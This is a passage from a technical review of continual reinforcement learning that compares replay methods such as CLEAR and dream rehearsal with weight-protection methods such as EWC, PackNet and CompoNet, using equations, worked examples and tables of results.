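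*ARROW* therefore splits its memory equally between a first-in-first-out buffer and a reservoir. The paper compares its agent, a version of DreamerV3, with ordinary DreamerV3, which had a single first-in-first-out buffer of the same total size, about 524,000 observations. The agents learned either six unrelated Atari games or six visual variants of the platform game CoinRun. The table gives medians over five runs. Forward transfer here is the relative difference between the agent's average score on a task and that of an agent trained only on that task.

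| Tasks | Forgetting, split buffer | Forgetting, single buffer | Transfer, split buffer | Transfer, single buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.12 | 2.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| Atari, reversed order | 0.26 | 0.89 | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| CoinRun | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| CoinRun, reversed order | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The split buffer reduced forgetting in every case and usually lowered forward transfer. The first row exaggerates both effects because DreamerV3 scored far above the level that counts as 1 on one game, Frostbite, so its score could fall further. Giving the reservoir three quarters of the memory lowered forgetting on Atari to 0.02 but also lowered transfer to −0.47, although results varied a lot between runs.

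### Why PPO cannot reuse old data directly

PPO could keep a reservoir too, but its objective is poorly suited to old transitions. The probability ratio $\rho$ in the objective starts at 1 for a fresh batch, but it can start far from 1 for an old transition, because the denominator is the action's probability under an earlier policy that may have been very different.

If the agent once chose a good action with probability 0.9 and now chooses it with probability 0.05, the ratio is 0.056. The ratio multiplies the gradient, so a transition that could restore this nearly forgotten action has about an eighteenth of its normal influence. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.02 and the current policy chooses it with probability 0.6, the ratio is 30. Clipping then removes the transition's gradient if the action did well. If the action did badly, clipping doesn't apply, and the transition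 has thirty times its normal influence.

The problem is worse for robots. If the average action has moved by three standard deviations in each of four dimensions, the old average action has a ratio of about $e^{-18}$, or roughly one in 65 million.

Using the current policy's probability in the denominator would bring the ratio back to 1 but bias the update, because the old batch contains actions in the old policy's proportions, and the rewards that followed each action depended on what the old policy did next. Khetarpal and colleagues note that past data is in general hard for replay methods to use when the current policy behaves very differently.

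### How CLEAR mixes new and old data

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, introduced CLEAR, a method that lets an actor-critic agent use old data despite this problem. CLEAR trains on a mixture of new and replayed experience, normally half of each. It stores the observation, action and reward at each step, along with the action probabilities $\mu$ and value estimate that the network produced at the time.

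CLEAR corrects for the difference between policies with V-trace, an existing method for computing the critic's targets from another policy's data. The target for the state at time $t$ is

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t}\Big(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1}\min(\bar c,\rho_i)\Big)\min(\bar\rho,\rho_k)\,\delta_k, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k|s_k)}{\mu(a_k|s_k)}.$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the critic's one-step error, as in PPO, and $\bar c$ and $\bar\rho$ are upper limits on the ratios. If both limits are 1 and the ratios at two successive steps are 0.5 and 30, the first error gets a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.5 × 1, before discounting. The limits prevent any transition from dominating the update, and rewards count for little when they followed actions the current policy would rarely take. The actor's update uses the same limited ratio.

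V-trace prevents huge weights but not tiny ones, so it can't restore a nearly forgotten action by itself. CLEAR therefore adds two losses on replayed data:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \big(V_\theta(s) - V_{\text{stored}}(s)\big)^2.$$

The first loss is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to imitate recorded behaviour. The second trains the critic to match its recorded value estimates. Together they keep the network close to its old outputs in old states, which also keeps the ratios closer to 1 and makes V-trace more reliable.

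Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three tasks in a 3D maze environment, with the agent cycling through the tasks repeatedly. The table shows the average reward over all of training, with three runs per method.

| Training | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
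| Tasks in turn, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Tasks in turn, CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without the cloning losses | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

Replay with V-trace accounted for most of the improvement, and cloning added a smaller amount. Both fast learning and good memory raise these averages, but the learning curves showed little or no drop when CLEAR switched tasks.

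Fresh data mattered for learning new tasks. Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the sequence. When half the training data was new, the agent learned this task equally well wherever it appeared. When all the data was replayed, the agent learned the task less well the later it appeared, because the task then made up a smaller part of the buffer.

The buffer could be small relative to the 900 million frames of training. A buffer of 50 million frames did about as well as one of 450 million, and one of 5 million led to only slight forgetting. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did much better than elastic weight consolidation and slightly better than Progress & Compress, which repeatedly merges new skills into a protected network. Both of those methods, unlike CLEAR, required information about when the task changed.

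The conditions favoured replay. The maze tasks didn't conflict, since one network trained on all of them together learned them as well as separate networks did. Each task also came back regularly.

### Copying behaviour instead of relearning it

The behavioural-cloning loss is useful well beyond CLEAR. An agent can add it to almost any algorithm's own objective:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim M}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

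$M$ is a store of old states, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the agent holds on to its old behaviour. $L_{\text{RL}}$ can be PPO's usual clipped loss on fresh data alone, or SAC's usual actor loss.

The second term uses only a record of what the old policy did in each state. Because it contains no rewards, next states or probability ratios, the same loss suits both on-policy and off-policy learners. If the rewards later change, the record remains correct, whereas a critic trained on the old rewards learns false values.

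The loss also works when the agent has almost forgotten an action. In a network that chooses among discrete actions, a gradient step on the cloning loss changes the score of action $a$ in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s) - \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

If the old probability was 0.9 and the current one is 0.05, the push is 0.85, close to its maximum. With an importance-weighted policy gradient, the push shrinks as the current probability falls.

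The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. Suppose the old policy chose equally between two actions and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The loss above is 1.61, but swapping the policies would reduce it to 0.64. The order used above penalizes the agent heavily for dropping an action that the old policy used.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. In policy distillation, a trained policy is the teacher and a new or later network is the student. The student learns more from the teacher's full set of action probabilities than from a record of single actions, because the probabilities show, for example, that the teacher would have gone left 60% of the time and right 40%. The offline actor in Reset and Distill learns this way, and ClonEx-SAC uses the same idea to preserve its actor.

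The quality of the cloned behaviour depends on the policy being cloned. CLEAR stores the network's outputs at the time of each step, so its earliest records come from an unskilled policy. Rolnick and colleagues expect this to matter less as better policies fill more of the buffer. If the end of a task is known, the agent can avoid the problem by saving a copy of the trained actor at that point and using it to label the stored states.

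Cloning can't resolve a conflict where the same observation now calls for a different action, because the loss pulls the agent back toward the old action. Rolnick and colleagues also warn that fitting old behaviour could do harm if the set of available actions changes.

### Why keeping everything failed in Continual World

The results of replay in Continual World seem puzzling given CLEAR's success. Wołczyk and colleagues combined SAC with each of two methods that use old data and tested them on the full sequence of twenty tasks. Perfect Memory keeps every transition and trains on random batches drawn from all of them. A-GEM (Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory) uses a small store of old data to correct the direction of each update.

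If $g$ is the gradient on new data and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on old data, A-GEM leaves $g$ alone when their dot product is positive. When it is negative, A-GEM replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}\,g_{\text{old}}.$$

For example, with $g = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{old}} = (-1, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its dot product with $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero, so to a first approximation the step no longer harms the old tasks.

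| Method | Success right after training | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The first column is again final success plus forgetting. The two replay methods failed in opposite ways. A-GEM learned the tasks and then forgot them, almost exactly as an agent with no protection against forgetting did. Perfect Memory didn't learn the tasks well enough to have much to forget.

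This is partly because Perfect Memory's batches contained little data from the current task late in training. Halfway through the last task, only 0.5 million of the 19.5 million stored transitions came from that task. A batch of 512 therefore included about 13 of them, whereas sequential fine-tuning trained on 128 transitions from the current task at every update. CLEAR avoids this problem by always reserving part of each batch for new data. Smaller reservoirs didn't help in Continual World, since they keep the same proportions. With the standard batch size of 128, no version exceeded the 0.05 of sequential fine-tuning.

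Wołczyk and colleagues mainly blame the critic, which has to keep fitting the old data. They found that elastic weight consolidation also performed much worse when it protected the critic than when it protected only the actor. For A-GEM, they also suggest that gradients in reinforcement learning are too noisy for a correction based on one small batch. By the last task, a batch of 128 old transitions would contain only about seven from each earlier task.

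Even perfect recall of the data would not have guaranteed success, because replay tries to imitate training on all the tasks at once, and that does not always work well. In Continual World, an agent trained this way did worse than PackNet, with a success rate of only 0.51, or 0.65 when the researchers put the tasks' rewards on a common scale. In the maze tasks, joint training worked as well as separate training.

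### Rehearsing generated experience

An agent could also generate the data it rehearses instead of storing it. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) traces this idea, known as pseudo-rehearsal or generative replay, to Robins's 1995 work. A generative model learns to produce examples like the old data, and the agent trains on them together with new examples.

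Agents such as DreamerV3 already contain a suitable generator in their world model, which they train on stored data and use to simulate practice for the actor. The current policy chooses the actions in the simulation, so the probability ratio is 1 and PPO's problem with old data does not arise. A buffer of old transitions can therefore supply fresh on-policy practice in an old environment. Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues built Continual-Dreamer on this principle. On two sets of small game worlds, it outperformed earlier methods that work without task labels.

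In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) tested the usual assumption that an actor would keep its skills as long as the world model stayed accurate. Nijjer trained DreamerV3 on four small grid worlds in sequence, keeping all the data. In all three runs, the agent ended with good scores on three tasks but only 0.25 to 0.51 on the second, which required finding a way through walls. The actor had lost the behaviour, although the world model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as before and the critic's values were still high.

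Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill without any new experience. DreamerV3's normal reinforcement learning inside the simulation failed in all three runs, but imitation succeeded in all three. The agent generated trajectories, scored them with the world model, and learned to imitate the best quarter. This raised its scores in the real environment from 0.38, 0.66 and 0.66 to 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85. It is still unknown why reinforcement learning failed on the same simulated data. One untested explanation is that the critic's overoptimistic estimates mislead the actor.

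Dream rehearsal applies this repair regularly during training. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the agent does 50 imitation updates for each earlier task, starting from stored states. The agent kept every skill in all three runs on four tasks and in three runs on a sequence of eight. Cloning real successful episodes also worked, but it scored lower on the hardest task (0.68 compared with 0.82).

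The simulated trajectories have to be scored correctly. In an early version, the model kept adding value after the simulated episode had ended. On a task with lava, between 10% and 38% of the trajectories the agent imitated led straight into the lava.

These results come from one agent design in simple worlds, with three runs per experiment, and Nijjer left out tasks that the agent couldn't learn when trained on them alone. They are consistent with the *ARROW* results. The split buffer kept the old data that a world model needs, while Nijjer's agent had all its data and still lost a skill. Old data may therefore be necessary for this kind of agent but not always enough.

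None of these studies went beyond eight tasks, and the methods won't extend to hundreds without changes. Dream rehearsal needs more imitation updates as tasks accumulate. With seven earlier tasks it needs 350 per 2,000 steps, and with a hundred it would need 5,000. The reservoir in *ARROW* holds 512 segments of play, which is about 85 for each of six games but would be only five for each of a hundred. *ARROW* acknowledges that an agent with a finite buffer will eventually forget tasks it never revisits.

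Dream rehearsal still stores the raw data. Recent work on robots that learn by imitation has begun to avoid this. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) presents a robot model that generates practice demonstrations from the instructions for old tasks and what the robot currently sees. This reduced forgetting in simulation and on real robots, but the generated images got worse over long sequences. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* starts from the instruction alone. *RIFAR* (2026) warns that a robot that practises on unchecked generated sequences may reinforce the generator's mistakes. None of these three systems learns from rewards, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would still work with the same errors.

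### Working out the environment from recent history

Replay helps only if the agent can tell which environment its data come from. Caccia and colleagues give SAC this ability with a recurrent network. Their method, 3RL, stores whole trajectories. At each step, the recurrent network condenses the last 15 observations, actions and rewards into 30 numbers, which the actor and critics receive along with the current observation.

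3RL can also limit replayed data to 80% of each batch, so that at least 20% always comes from the current task. The implementation keeps two buffers, so it must be told when the task changes, but Caccia and colleagues point out that favouring recent data would have the same effect without that information.

On a sequence of twenty robot-arm tasks with 500,000 steps each, 3RL was the only method tested that performed as well as its own multi-task version, which trained on all the tasks at once. Adding 3RL's recurrent network to SAC helped only when one agent had to handle several tasks. When agents learned each task separately, it lowered performance by 8.2% on average.

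Matching joint training is a modest achievement if joint training does badly. On the ten Continual World tasks, in a newer and harder version of the simulator, 3RL and the other continual learners learned only four. On all but the first of those four, 3RL learned faster than both the other continual learners and agents trained from scratch. Caccia and colleagues also note that these tasks are fairly easy to tell apart. Inferring a slight change in friction from 15 steps would be harder.

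### The costs of keeping old data

Storing past experience takes much less space for robots that observe a few numbers than for agents that see images. Each Continual World transition consists of about 29 numbers, so all 20 million fit into roughly 2.3 gigabytes. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes about 12 kilobytes uncompressed. At that size, the half million observations in *ARROW* take about 6 gigabytes, and a buffer of 450 million, the largest that Rolnick and colleagues used, would take more than 5 terabytes.

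Computation can be a bigger burden than storage. In experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, training with a reservoir took 2.2 times as long as sequential fine-tuning, mainly because of the larger batches, and A-GEM took about 1.5 times as long. Caccia and colleagues point out that practising every old task equally requires computing power in proportion to the number of tasks. If computing power is fixed, each new task leaves less of it for learning the current one.

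Privacy may rule out storing old experience. A household robot's buffer contains images of the people who live there, and an assistant's buffer may contain its users' conversations. Generating old experience avoids keeping the originals, but a model trained on private images may still reproduce parts of them.

Finally, stored data can become false, as they did for the robots with broken legs. A reservoir makes this worse because it is designed to keep the oldest records. Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues note that replay can slow new learning and cause forgetting when only the rewards change. *ARROW* describes an earlier remedy for a change in one part of an environment. When the agent collects new data there, its buffer discards old records of nearby states instead of the oldest records overall. This removes the false data and keeps what is still true elsewhere, but the agent would need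 the discarded records if the change were reversed.

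## Protecting or separating the network's weights

An agent can preserve an old skill by limiting changes to the weights that the skill depends on, or by giving each task its own weights. Unlike replay, these approaches don't need old transitions while the agent learns the new task, which makes them attractive for PPO.

### How elastic weight consolidation chooses what to protect

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls each weight toward its old value as the network learns a new task, and pulls harder on weights that matter more to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They reasoned that a large network can solve a task with many different sets of weights, so a solution to the new task probably exists close to the old one.

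Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of the old task and $\Delta = \theta - \theta^*$ the change since then. For a small change, the old loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. If training reached a minimum, the gradient is zero and only the last term matters. Second derivatives are expensive to compute for a large network, so EWC replaces $H$ with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. For a policy, its entries are

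$$F_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\theta^*}}\left[\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\partial\theta_j}\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

In a well-trained classifier, $F$ is close to $H$, so the old loss rises by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which means a trillion entries for a million weights. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal entries $F_i$ and adds them to the new task's loss as a penalty:

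$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, with $F_1 = 4$ and $F_2 = 0.01$. The new task requires them to add up to 4, and its loss is half the squared error of the sum. Ordinary gradient descent moves both weights equally, to (2, 2), and the old loss rises by ½(4 + 0.01), or about 2. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC moves the weights to about (1.005, 2.975), which almost solves the new task and raises the old loss by only about 0.02.

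The simpler L2 method uses the same penalty with every $F_i$ set to 1. In this example, the weights end at about (1.67, 1.67), which raises the old loss by 0.89 and leaves a loss of 0.22 on the new task. L2 does worse on both tasks because it penalizes changes to the unimportant weight as heavily as changes to the important one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained classifiers on images of digits and shuffled the pixels differently for each task. L2 reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task well, while EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn. They then trained DQN agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They capped each game's score at 1, roughly human level, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. Agents trained with EWC learned several games but did not match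 ten separate networks.

Besides EWC, the agents in the Atari experiment had the help of a separate replay buffer for each game they recognized and some game-specific weights in each layer.

### Where the approximation breaks down

Dropping the off-diagonal entries causes trouble when two weights have to change together. The earlier estimator, with weights (0.5, 0.5), gives the old state (1, 1) its correct value of 1. A new state (1, 0) has a value of 0, and the weights (0, 1) would fit both states. Treating the estimate as the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 makes the full Fisher penalty proportional to $(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)^2$. This penalty is zero when one weight falls by as much as the other rises, so it leads to (0, 1).

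The diagonal penalty is proportional to $\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2$ and forbids this exchange. The second weight stays at 0.5 because the new state doesn't use it, and the first settles at

$$w_1 = \frac{0.5\,\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The error is now $w_1$ on the new state and $0.5-w_1$ on the old one, so the two errors add up to 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent learns the new value well, but most of the error is on the old state. With $\lambda = 10$, most of the error is on the new state. No value of $\lambda$ produces the weights that fit both states.

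Reinforcement learning adds two further problems. For a policy, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new behaviour rather than the loss of reward. A slight change in steering may be harmless on an open road but disastrous beside a cliff, and the Fisher information does not reflect this difference. The derivation also assumes that the old loss is at a minimum, but agents often move to the next task after a fixed number of steps, whether or not they have finished learning.

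The penalty also depends on how certain the policy is. For continuous actions, Wołczyk and colleagues derive the formula

$$F_i = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{\sigma_\ell^2}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\ell}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{\partial\sigma_\ell}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of action dimension $\ell$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1 and the derivatives stay the same, the penalty becomes a hundred times as strong. Since PPO often shrinks $\sigma$ during training, a value of $\lambda$ that suits one task may be far too high after another.

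With discrete actions, by contrast, a very certain policy gets little protection, even though a large enough change in the weights could still reverse its choice. If the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the Fisher information for the difference between their scores is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher estimates by adding random noise to the weights of trained Atari agents. The agents tolerated noise better when it was concentrated on weights with low Fisher values, so the estimates are informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, did as much damage as noise merely concentrated on the weights with low values. EWC evidently underestimates how much some weights matter.

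Implementations also differ in how they calculate $F$. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five methods on image classification. Some widely used software sums the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients of +1 and −1 cancel out, although both indicate that the weight matters. With this shortcut, the best $\lambda$ was orders of magnitude larger than with exact calculation. On the harder of two benchmarks, the best accuracy was 83.4% with the shortcut, 84.9% with exact calculation and 69.5% without EWC. A value of $\lambda$ from one paper may therefore not work in another that calculates $F$ differently.

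### PPO with elastic weight consolidation

Nolle and colleagues added EWC to PPO in their parking study. They used an online version that stores one running total of the Fisher information instead of a separate record for each task:

$$F^{\text{total}} \leftarrow \gamma_{\text{EWC}}\,F^{\text{total}} + F^{\text{latest}}.$$

Online EWC penalizes movement away from the weights at the end of the most recent task. The constant $\gamma_{\text{EWC}}$ controls how quickly protection for older tasks fades. While the agent learns the fourth task, the first task's Fisher information is multiplied by 0.81 if $\gamma_{\text{EWC}}$ is 0.9, but by only 0.01 if it is 0.1.

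| $\lambda$ | $\gamma_{\text{EWC}}$ | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No EWC | – | 0.058 | −0.904 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.067 | −0.818 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.062 | −0.813 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.031 | −0.820 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.062 | −0.764 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.062 | −0.773 |

Even EWC's best setting prevented only about 15% of the loss. Mixed training showed that one network can perform all four parking tasks, so suitable weights exist, but EWC didn't find them. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 halved forward transfer without reducing forgetting. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty made new tasks harder to learn, but their forward transfer score doesn't measure learning speed, so it can't confirm this.

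The study tried only a narrow range of $\lambda$, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 100,000 with SAC and chose 10,000, though the scales aren't comparable. A much stronger penalty might have preserved more of PPO's parking skill, but it probably would have impaired new learning. In the robot-arm comparison by Dziarmaga and colleagues, EWC removed nearly all of PPO's forgetting, though PPO had learned those tasks poorly.

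Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because a weak penalty allows forgetting and a strong one blocks learning. In the linear example, any gain on one task is an equal loss on the other. But when Tomilin and colleagues weakened the penalties in their Doom benchmark, the agents forgot more without learning new tasks noticeably better. If the penalties for successive tasks add up, a setting that works for the second task may also be too strict by the tenth. Researchers usually choose the value that gives the best final score on the whole sequence, which an agent facing unknown future tasks can't do.

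### Giving each task its own weights

PackNet avoids the compromise by reserving part of a network for each task. It was originally a method for image classifiers. In Continual World, it works as follows:

1. Train all the weights that no earlier task has reserved. The reserved weights still contribute to the output but cannot change.
2. Keep the most important of the newly trained weights, up to a fixed share of the network, and set the rest to zero. This is called pruning.
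3. Retrain the kept weights, because pruning damages the policy. Wołczyk and colleagues use 100,000 extra training steps on data already in SAC's buffer.
4. Freeze the kept weights and record which task they belong to. The next task can use the others.

To perform an old task, the agent switches off all the weights that later tasks added. The network then computes exactly what it did when training on that task ended, so forgetting is impossible if the agent selects the right task.

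With twenty tasks, PackNet gives each one 5% of the network, or about 10,000 of the nearly 200,000 weights in the hidden layers of a Continual World actor. The designer has to know the number of tasks in advance to choose this share. PackNet also reserves new weights when a task is repeated, because it can't detect that the old ones would work. Step 3 is harder for PPO, which has no large store of valid data for retraining.

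Progressive networks add capacity instead of dividing it up. For each new task, the agent gets a new network, called a column, and freezes all earlier columns. Links from the frozen columns let the new one use their features. If $h_i^{(k)}$ is the output of layer $i$ in column $k$, a simple version computes

$$h_i^{(k)} = f\Big(W_i^{(k)}h_{i-1}^{(k)} + \sum_{j<k}U_i^{(k,j)}h_{i-1}^{(j)}\Big).$$

Training changes only the new column's weights $W^{(k)}$ and its incoming links $U^{(k,j)}$. If the old features are useless, the agent can learn to ignore the links. But the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, because each column needs links from all its predecessors. For example, 20 tasks require 190 sets of links, and 100 tasks require 4,950.

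| Method | Must know when the task changes | Must know the task when tested | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Yes, to record the old weights and their importance | Only if tasks have separate output layers or conflict | One network, plus the stored weights and Fisher values |
| PackNet | Yes | Yes, to select the right weights | Enough unused weights for every future task |
| Progressive networks | Yes | Yes, to select the right column | A new column for each task |

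### How the methods compare

Wołczyk and colleagues tested EWC, L2 and PackNet with SAC on the full Continual World sequence, with 20 runs per method. The first column is final success plus forgetting.

| Method | Success right after training | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
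| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

L2, EWC and PackNet all almost eliminated forgetting, but they differed in how well agents initially learned each task. Agents learned more with EWC than with L2, as EWC's selective penalty should allow, but less than with unprotected fine-tuning. With PackNet, they learned no less than with fine-tuning.

PackNet did not fully solve the transfer problem, though. Wołczyk and colleagues also tested sequences of three tasks in which the first strongly helped with the third but the second did not. An ideal agent would learn the third task at least as well as if it had skipped the second. But training on the second task reduced the benefit of the first, even with PackNet, which still had the first task's weights. Keeping useful weights evidently doesn't guarantee that the network will use them well on a later task.

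EWC does not always outperform L2. Its estimates of each weight's importance gave no visible benefit in the Doom benchmark, where L2 had higher average performance on all five task sequences. On the eight tasks with different goals, L2 scored 0.71 and EWC 0.65, compared with 0.82 for PackNet and 0.44 for sequential fine-tuning. Agents forgot almost nothing with either penalty, but forward transfer was −0.32 with L2 and −0.38 with EWC.

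### Why the critic usually stays unprotected

Most of these SAC experiments apply the penalty or freezing only to the actor. The agent doesn't need its critic to perform old tasks, and protecting old value estimates makes new ones harder to learn, so the actor also trains on less accurate estimates.

Tomilin and colleagues tested the effect of constraining the critic on six methods in Doom. It generally lowered performance, most of all for methods that penalize weight changes. Wołczyk and colleagues had also found that it lowered EWC's performance in Continual World, even though they searched separately for the best penalty strength with a constrained critic.

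If the old task returns for further training, a critic that has forgotten it has to relearn the old values. Both benchmarks also used SAC. Protecting the critic could cause similar harm in PPO, because a poor critic makes the advantage estimates less accurate, but the harm may be smaller because PPO relies less on its critic. Many versions of PPO share layers between the actor and the critic, so a penalty on those layers constrains both.

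### Tying PPO to slower copies of itself

EWC and PackNet require a signal when a task ends, which is impossible to provide if the environment changes gradually. Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath introduced policy consolidation for this case in 2019. It builds on PPO and keeps several copies of the policy in a chain. The first copy acts in the environment and learns from rewards. Each of the others learns to imitate its neighbours, and copies further along the chain change more slowly.

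KL penalties link each copy of the policy to its neighbours, so new behaviour gradually spreads to the slower copies, and these pull the acting policy back toward its past behaviour. This limits the gradual drift that PPO's clipping allows.

In a simplified example, suppose a copy moves 1% of the way toward a new policy in each round. After 500 rounds, less than 1% of the old policy's influence remains. If the copy moves only 0.01% per round, about 95% remains. A chain of copies that move at many different speeds can therefore retain behaviour from both the recent and the distant past without a signal that marks the end of a task.

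Kaplanis and colleagues found that the method improved continual learning over their baselines on simulated control problems, including pairs of alternating tasks. But the slow copies forget too if a new task lasts long enough. The method also measures differences in behaviour on data from the current policy, so it does little to directly protect behaviour in states the agent no longer visits. The KL penalty in the NetHack experiments had the same weakness.

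### Reusing frozen knowledge

Newer methods are designed to make better use of what the network learned on earlier tasks. CompoNet, the method in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, adds a small policy module for each task and freezes the earlier ones. The new module receives the actions that the earlier policies would take, whereas progressive networks link hidden layers.

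The module first gives each earlier policy a weight that depends on the current state, and takes the weighted average of their outputs. Suppose three earlier policies choose "left" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average gives "left" a probability of 0.75. A new internal policy then adjusts or overrides this result. If an earlier policy already solves the task, the module can pass on that policy's output.

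The experiments used SAC for twenty robot-arm tasks, and PPO for ten versions of the Atari game Space Invaders and seven of Freeway. Each task lasted 1 million steps, and each result is an average over ten runs. The table gives final success, with forward transfer in brackets.

| Method | Robot arm, SAC | Space Invaders, PPO | Freeway, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.03 (−0.21) | 0.44 (0.73) | 0.15 (0.64) |
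| Fine-tuning, saving a copy after each task | 0.37 (−0.21) | 0.99 (0.73) | 0.81 (0.64) |
| PackNet | 0.24 (−0.67) | 0.63 (0.36) | 0.51 (0.31) |
| Progressive networks | 0.41 (−0.04) | 0.71 (0.10) | 0.47 (0.30) |
| CompoNet | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.94 (0.80) |

Simply saving a copy of the network after each task (second row) prevents forgetting as completely as any of these methods, and the next task can still start from the latest weights. CompoNet clearly improved on this only in Freeway. In Space Invaders the two were practically equal, and on the robot-arm tasks the difference of 0.05 was small compared with standard deviations of almost 0.5. PackNet did much worse on the robot-arm tasks here than in Continual World, but these experiments used a newer version of the simulator.

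The PPO results also show that on-policy agents can transfer a great deal between similar tasks. PPO agents fine-tuned sequentially learned new versions of both games much faster than agents trained from scratch, even though they forgot the old versions.

Two further experiments tested how well CompoNet chooses among earlier policies. When one of five earlier policies already solved the task and the others acted randomly, CompoNet relied on the useful policy and learned quickly. When all the earlier policies were random, it learned about as well as an agent starting from scratch. The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Computation also increases because every action requires the outputs of all the earlier modules, although in tests with up to 300 tasks it grew more slowly than the theoretical upper bound. CompoNet must be told when the task changes and which task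 it faces.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine differences between weights instead of actions. Their method, CKA-RL, uses the weights from the first task as a fixed base and stores what the agent learns on each later task as a vector of changes to that base. For task $k$, the network's weights are

$$\theta_k = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j<k}\alpha_j v_j + v_k.$$

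The agent learns the new vector $v_k$ and the mixing weights $\alpha_j$, which are positive and add up to 1. The pool also contains a vector of zeros, so the agent can put nearly all the weight on it if the old changes don't help. For example, suppose the base is (1, 1) and the old changes are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.2). If each old change gets a mixing weight of 0.25 and the zero vector gets 0.5, the agent starts from (1.1, 0.95).

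When the pool is full, CKA-RL finds the two vectors that point in the most similar directions and replaces them with their average, which limits the memory needed for new learning. But the average generally differs from both originals, so an agent that has to perform an old task exactly as before must also keep that task's own weights. Across three benchmarks, Hu and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods of 4.20% in overall performance and 8.02% in forward transfer. The method only changes how the weights are combined, so it can in principle work with on-policy or off-policy learning.

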